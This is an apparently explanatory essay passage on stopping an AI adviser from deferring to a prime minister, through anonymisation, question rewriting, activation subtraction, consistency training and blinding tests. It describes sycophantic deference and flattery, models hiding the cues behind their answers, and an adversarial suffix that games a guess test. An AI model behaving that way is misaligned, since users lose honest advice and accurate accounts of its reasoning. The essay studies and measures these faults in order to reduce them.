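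Wrong guesses affect her aides too. On the office figures, 34% of the questions worded like Dahl's come from her. With names visible, the model gives way to her 40% of the time and to her aides 20% of the time, for an average of 26.8%. With names hidden, if the rate rises in a straight line with $p$, everyone gets 26.8%. Dahl's advice improves, her aides' advice gets worse, and total deference stays the same. If the model gives way fully once $p$ exceeds 30%, everyone gets 40%, so blinding doesn't help Dahl and doubles the rate for her aides. Blinding reduces the average only if the rate rises slowly at first, like the square of $p$. The aides' rate matters because much of what Dahl decides depends on memos they have checked with the same assistant.

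A partial blind could also give Dahl too much confidence in the advice. People are poor judges of when an AI is flattering them. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. The experiments didn't test the effect of believing that a model doesn't know who you are, but that belief would give Dahl another reason to trust an answer she likes.

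Suppose that half of Dahl's plans are good, and that the model endorses every good plan and also endorses a bad one whenever it defers to her. If it defers on 40% of the bad plans, 29% of the plans it endorses are bad. If it defers on 20%, the figure is 17%. Dahl may assume that blinding has lowered the rate to 20% when the model has guessed who she is and still defers 40% of the time. She will then put the chance that an endorsed plan is bad at 17% instead of 29%. Without blinding, she would at least have known that the model had seen her name, and might have asked someone else.

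## Removing the remaining cues, and testing whether it worked

Dahl's staff can avoid that kind of false confidence by removing more of the cues and measuring how much the remaining cues change the advice.

### Rewriting the text

A filter that deletes names and titles works from a list, so it misses anything that a reader has to infer. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, replaced the list with a model that guesses. Their method is a loop:

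1. An inference model reads the text and guesses the writer's traits, with its reasons.
2. A second model uses those guesses to rewrite the revealing passages, either deleting them or making them vaguer.
3. The inference model tries again, seeing only the new text. The loop ends when it can no longer guess, or after a set number of rounds.

On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labelled traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's masking tool had deleted names, places and the like. With GPT-4 running the guess-and-rewrite loop, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The loop seems to work because of the guesses, since five rounds of GPT-4 rewriting the comments without seeing guesses protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop.

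The rewriting also loses some of the meaning. People who compared synthetic texts with their rewritten versions scored how well the meaning was preserved at 0.79 out of 1 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Masking scored only 0.47.

The loop hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4's accuracy was 1.3% for labels that gave a city but 46.1% for those that gave a country. Similarly, a rewrite might stop a model from telling Dahl apart from other prime ministers but leave it in little doubt that a prime minister is asking.

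Staab and colleagues left writing style out of their study, and they point out that a better guesser may succeed on text where a weaker one fails. Dahl's office should therefore use a guesser at least as capable as the adviser. But the guesser has to read the original message, so the office would prefer to run it on its own computers, which probably can't run a model that good. Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, came close to GPT-4 in these tests, but today's advisers are much stronger than either.

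The adviser needs some of the facts that identify Dahl. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that tries to keep such facts. It works out what a message is for, collects the phrases that support each guess about the writer, and removes or blurs the ones that the purpose doesn't require. The researchers compared the program with the loop on two collections of Reddit-style comments.

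| Collection and method | Traits guessed correctly | Occupations guessed correctly | Usefulness of the text (1 = original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalReddit, original | 65.0% | 57.4% | 1 |
| PersonalReddit, guess-and-rewrite loop | 36.5% | 23.1% | 0.789 |
| PersonalReddit, purpose-based rewriting | 35.3% | 20.4% | 0.923 |
| SynthPAI, original | 60.7% | 70.7% | 1 |
| SynthPAI, guess-and-rewrite loop | 33.4% | 12.7% | 0.721 |
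| SynthPAI, purpose-based rewriting | 41.0% | 33.8% | 0.923 |

On PersonalReddit, the newer method looks better on every measure. On SynthPAI, it kept the text more useful, but the guesser recovered occupations more than twice as often as after the loop. The usefulness score also counts overlap with the original wording, which favours a method that changes less. The conflict between hiding the asker and keeping the text useful would be sharper in Dahl's case, because good advice on calling an election depends on the decision-maker's powers.

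*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes a version of the loop called TRACE, which also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced the guess. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic comments from 71% to 28%, while the original loop cut it to 39%. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the two were about equal, at 27% and 26%. When Llama 2 13B did the guessing, TRACE reduced its accuracy on occupation from 51% to 17%, but on income only from 51% to 41%. The researchers attribute results like the one for income to the small number of categories, which makes lucky guesses more likely. The same problem could arise when a model guesses whether an asker is important, because there are only two categories.

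The same researchers also cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 54% to 2% by adding a string of characters to the end of the text. They had searched for a string that makes the reply start with "I" and then a word like "cannot", so the model declines to guess. Because all the cues are still in the text, a string like this could produce an excellent score on a guess test without making the advice any less deferential.

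### Rewriting the question

Some cues are part of the problem Dahl wants help with. Suppose she writes, "Ingrid Dahl here. The Greens have told me privately that they'll leave my coalition in March. I can dissolve parliament without a vote and we're four points ahead, so I'm inclined to call an election before they go. Should I?" Her staff could rewrite this in steps, making it more general each time.

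| Rewritten question | Cue that goes | What the adviser loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The Greens have told me privately that they'll leave my coalition in March. I can dissolve parliament without a vote and we're four points ahead, so I'm inclined to call an election before they go. Should I?" | Her name | The country, and with it the voting system and the history of early elections there |
| "The Greens have privately told the prime minister that they will leave her coalition in March. She can dissolve parliament without a vote, and her party is four points ahead. What are the arguments for and against an election before March, an election later, and a minority government?" | The first person and her preference | Her reason for hurrying |
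| "One party will probably leave a governing coalition within months. The head of government can dissolve parliament without a vote and has a small lead in the polls. What are the arguments for and against an early election, a later one, and a minority government?" | The Greens, the month and the private conversation | How good the evidence of a walkout is, how long she has, and which voters the Greens would take with them |
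| "What should a government consider before calling an early election?" | The coalition, the poll lead and the power to dissolve parliament | Whether she needs anyone's consent, and whether waiting would cost her the majority |
| "How have governments that called early elections fared?" | Any sign that someone has a decision to make | The decision, so the reply is a history lesson |

The second version is probably the best compromise, because it hides her opinion and removes little that the adviser needs. The third is also usable if her staff restore the deadline ("within five months") and describe the voting system without naming the country. The fourth could come from almost anyone interested in politics, but the reply might recommend waiting without considering that Dahl is about to lose her majority.

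Her staff can check how much a rewrite worsens the advice by sending the AI several versions. Someone who knows the full situation, but not which version produced which reply, then marks any advice that the missing facts would have changed. If the third version's replies keep recommending a leisurely consultation with the Greens, that version is too general.

Staff could also send the question among similar ones, so that Dahl is one of several possible askers. In a table of personal data, the usual standard for this is k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to be indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others. Staab and colleagues mention a well-known flaw in this standard. If everyone in the group is male, an outsider still learns that the person is male. Similarly, if ten prime ministers pooled their questions, a model would have a one in ten chance of picking Dahl but would know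 that a prime minister was asking. The batch therefore has to mix ranks. Staff might request the same assessment for a prime minister's adviser, an opposition strategist, a newspaper columnist and a politics teacher.

The decoys also have to be in the same prompt as the real question. A model that handles each conversation separately can't see decoys in the others, so they can't affect its guess, although they might confuse a person reading the company's logs. No published test seems to have measured whether batching reduces deference. A model writing four assessments may also write each one less thoroughly.

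Alternatively, the staff could split the question into parts that many people might ask, such as how junior partners fare after leaving a coalition, and send each part in its own session. But someone who works for Dahl would then have to turn the answers into a recommendation.

### Starting from an empty session

Rewriting a question achieves little if the system then adds Dahl's profile to it. An empty session needs an account that isn't in her name, with memory, past chats, custom instructions and connected apps switched off. It also needs a standing instruction that doesn't mention the prime minister's office. A question is much stronger evidence that a leader is asking when it comes from that office than when it comes from a public chatbot, so deleting the mention could do more to hide her than several rounds of rewriting. Each question also needs a new session, so that the model can't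 combine clues from several questions.

To check that a session is empty, Dahl's staff could store an invented fact in her usual account, such as the name of a dog she doesn't own, and then ask for the dog's name in the new session. A correct answer would prove that information is carrying over from her account. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that the session is empty, since the system might retrieve other facts when the subject is an election.

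An empty session also contains no coalition agreement, no polling and no record of what the assistant advised last month. Staff have to paste in whatever the question needs, and they may not realise what they have left out. The assistant can't remind them about material it hasn't seen.

### Changing the model

Other remedies require access to the model's internals or its training. Dahl's staff can't apply these to a commercial chatbot, but its developer could, and an office that runs an open model could apply them to that model.

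Yan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of cues while a model recommended films. As Kumar and Chopra did with endorsements, they found the direction in which cues to a trait moved the model's internal numbers, then subtracted it as the model wrote its reply. Before subtracting, they removed the part of the direction shared with a second trait. They also varied the strength of the subtraction, up to five times the amount that exactly removes the component along that direction.

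The tests covered three small models in 18 settings, each with cues to two traits. Films associated with the target trait became significantly less common in seven settings, but films associated with the other trait stayed at the same level in only three of those. In the cleanest case, removing the gender direction from Mistral 7B lowered the share of gender-typed films by 17 percentage points and changed the share of race-typed films by less than one point. In a Qwen model, the shares of race-typed and age-typed films both fell, by 13 and 10 points respectively.

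Telling the models to ignore demographics worked less well than subtraction. On Qwen, subtraction at the highest strength had up to nine times the effect of the instruction. On Mistral, the instruction backfired for one trait in each pair. Subtraction lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.8 points.

Nobody seems to have tried subtracting a direction for political rank. If the direction for "head of government" overlapped with the one for "can dissolve parliament", subtracting it would remove a fact the advice depends on. Yan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the trait was gone from the model or had only stopped affecting its choice of films.

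Consistency training trains a model to give the same answer even when it can infer who is asking. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's reply to a clean prompt, then train the model to give that reply when the prompt also contains a cue that invites sycophancy. For Dahl, the clean prompt would be the neutral question, and the cued prompt would add her name and her preference. The method doesn't rely on hiding the asker, so it could work even on a question that only a prime minister would ask.

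The training may also teach a model to ignore information it should use. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) applied four such methods to two small models, using multiple-choice questions that were each preceded by a suggested answer. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on the same questions. Adjusting one method's training targets to account for whether the suggestion was right mostly just weakened its effect.

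The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Varying the position during training helped with this but not with the loss of correct suggestions. The models still used the internal components that carry a suggestion through to the answer. Resetting those components corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random ones corrected at most 12%.

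If larger models behave the same way, an adviser with this training might discount Dahl's report that the Greens are leaving, which is probably the most valuable part of her message. It might also resist her opinion at the top of a message but be swayed by the same opinion at the end of an attached memo. But multiple-choice questions are very different from political advice, and the suggestions in the experiment came with no supporting evidence, whereas Dahl has spoken to the Greens.

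Ordinary training for helpfulness can widen the differences in how a model answers different groups. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to write replies that a separate reward model would score more highly. The Qwen model's replies became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew, partly because the reward model scored an identical reply higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

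Their remedy adds a penalty for pairs that should get the same answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards for replies to the two prompts. Rewards for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, so the best version swaps the demographic words in one set of replies and scores both sets under the same prompt. All the remedies Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it. The penalty applies only to pairs that should match, so the model kept adapting its answers where the difference mattered, as legitimate tailoring requires. They warn about replies that flatter the powerful, but they didn't include rank in their pairs. A reward model that gives higher rewards for tact towards prime ministers could produce the same problem.

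### The guess test

To test whether the blinding conceals Dahl, her staff could give a model 100 of her blinded questions, each in a new session, and ask whether the prime minister or somebody else wrote it, with "cannot tell" also allowed as an answer. The number of right answers is hard to interpret by itself, because random guessing would get about half the questions right.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask patients whether they received a treatment or a placebo. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways of scoring the answers. Bang's index suits Dahl's case best because it scores each group separately:

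$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{cannot tell}}$$

The index runs from 1, when every guess is right, through 0, when right and wrong guesses are equal in number, to −1, when every guess is wrong. If the model is right about 50 of Dahl's questions, wrong about 20 and can't tell for 30, the index is $(50-20)/100 = 0.30$. By the usual rules of thumb, blinding is successful if the index is below 0.2 or, less strictly, below 0.3. Dahl's result fails the stricter rule and is on the boundary of the other. But with only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so the result is inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the estimate would take about 235 questions.

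A cautious model may answer "cannot tell" even when it could guess well. In a surgical trial, Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011), in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, asked patients who answered "don't know" to guess, then scored the results with and without those guesses. If the model guessed on Dahl's 30 undecided questions and got 20 right, the index would rise to $(70-30)/100 = 0.40$.

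The staff also need to run the test on questions that other people wrote. In one acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, for an index of −0.81. Most patients thought they had real acupuncture whichever kind they received, so the first index alone doesn't show that blinding failed.

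A model that always answers "the prime minister" can't tell Dahl from her aides, and would score 1 on her questions and −1 on theirs. This would be reassuring in a trial, because a belief the model holds about both groups can't explain a difference between them. It is less reassuring for Dahl, since a model that takes everyone for a prime minister may defer to everyone. Her staff should therefore look at each score as well as the sum.

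The index also assumes two possible answers. If the model had to name one of the office's 40 users, random guessing would score about −0.95, and an index of zero would mean it recognised people very well.

Real questions from a prime minister are scarce and often secret, so the staff might have to invent some. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe how they built a dataset called SynthPAI. They wrote 300 fictional profiles with the help of GPT-4, had models discuss everyday topics in character, and checked by hand which traits a reader could infer from each of the 7,823 comments. People could barely tell the comments from real ones. The staff could use the same method to produce questions from fictional ministers and aides. However, the researchers instructed the models to make their comments strongly reflect the profiles,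 so a guess test on questions produced this way might make the blinding look worse than it is.

### The swap test

A swap test measures invariance, which is what Dahl needs. Her staff write versions of a question that have the same facts, options and legal powers and differ only in the cues to who is asking. One version might come from Dahl and the other from an aide asking on her behalf.

To separate deference from honest agreement, the staff also reverse the opinion, so that each asker favours a spring election in one version and opposes it in another. Let $s$ be the share of replies that recommend a spring election. Then

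$$\text{deference} = (s_{\text{Dahl, for}} - s_{\text{Dahl, against}}) - (s_{\text{aide, for}} - s_{\text{aide, against}})$$

Suppose the model recommends it to Dahl 70% of the time when she is in favour and 30% when she is against, while the figures for the aide are 60% and 40%. Dahl's opinion moves the advice by 40 points and the aide's by 20, so the deference to Dahl is the difference, 20 points. The other 20 points are ordinary sycophancy, which the aide gets too and which hiding Dahl's name wouldn't remove.

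One reply to each version is too few to show an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect like this one, the staff would need about 180 replies to each of the four versions, all from new sessions. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 16 times as many. The replies should cover several decisions, since a result for one question may not hold for another. A control swap, such as changing one aide's name to another's, is also useful. If that moves the advice by 10 points, a 10-point difference between Dahl and the aide is probably just the effect of changing the wording.

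To see how well a partial blind works, the staff add Dahl's blinded question, again with the opinion both ways. Suppose the opinion moves the advice by 40 points when the question has her name on it, 20 when it comes from the aide, and 26 when it is blinded. The blinding has then kept $(40-26)/(40-20)$, or 70%, of the possible benefit. The staff can calculate this without knowing what the model guessed.

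Recommendations are easy to count, but a reply can recommend the same thing and still soften the warning. Before the test, the staff should list the main risks of the plan, then record how many of them each reply raises and whether it raises them before or after its recommendation. Demir and colleagues had models judge open-ended replies on four points that would be useful here:

- whether the core advice stays the same
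- whether the reply assumes the same level of ability
- whether the tone stays the same
- whether the reply comments on the person's identity when nobody asked

For Dahl, the most important point is that whoever grades the replies shouldn't know which version produced them, so someone has to delete any mention of "Prime Minister" from the replies before grading.

The replies should be ordinary prose rather than yes-or-no answers. A model trained with one of the methods that Demir and colleagues tested did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of fairness, but it kept inserting short phrases about the person's race or gender in longer replies.

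Asking the model whether it knows who is writing would be much quicker than either test, but it can't replace them. Claude denied knowing Patrick Stevens in one chat, although it could name him from his prose in another. A denial counts as at most one "cannot tell" in the guess test, and it may only reflect training not to name people. It also doesn't show whether the advice has changed. A promise from the model to treat everyone alike wouldn't help either. Gupta and colleagues note that models often change their answer because of a cue and then leave the cue out of their explanation.
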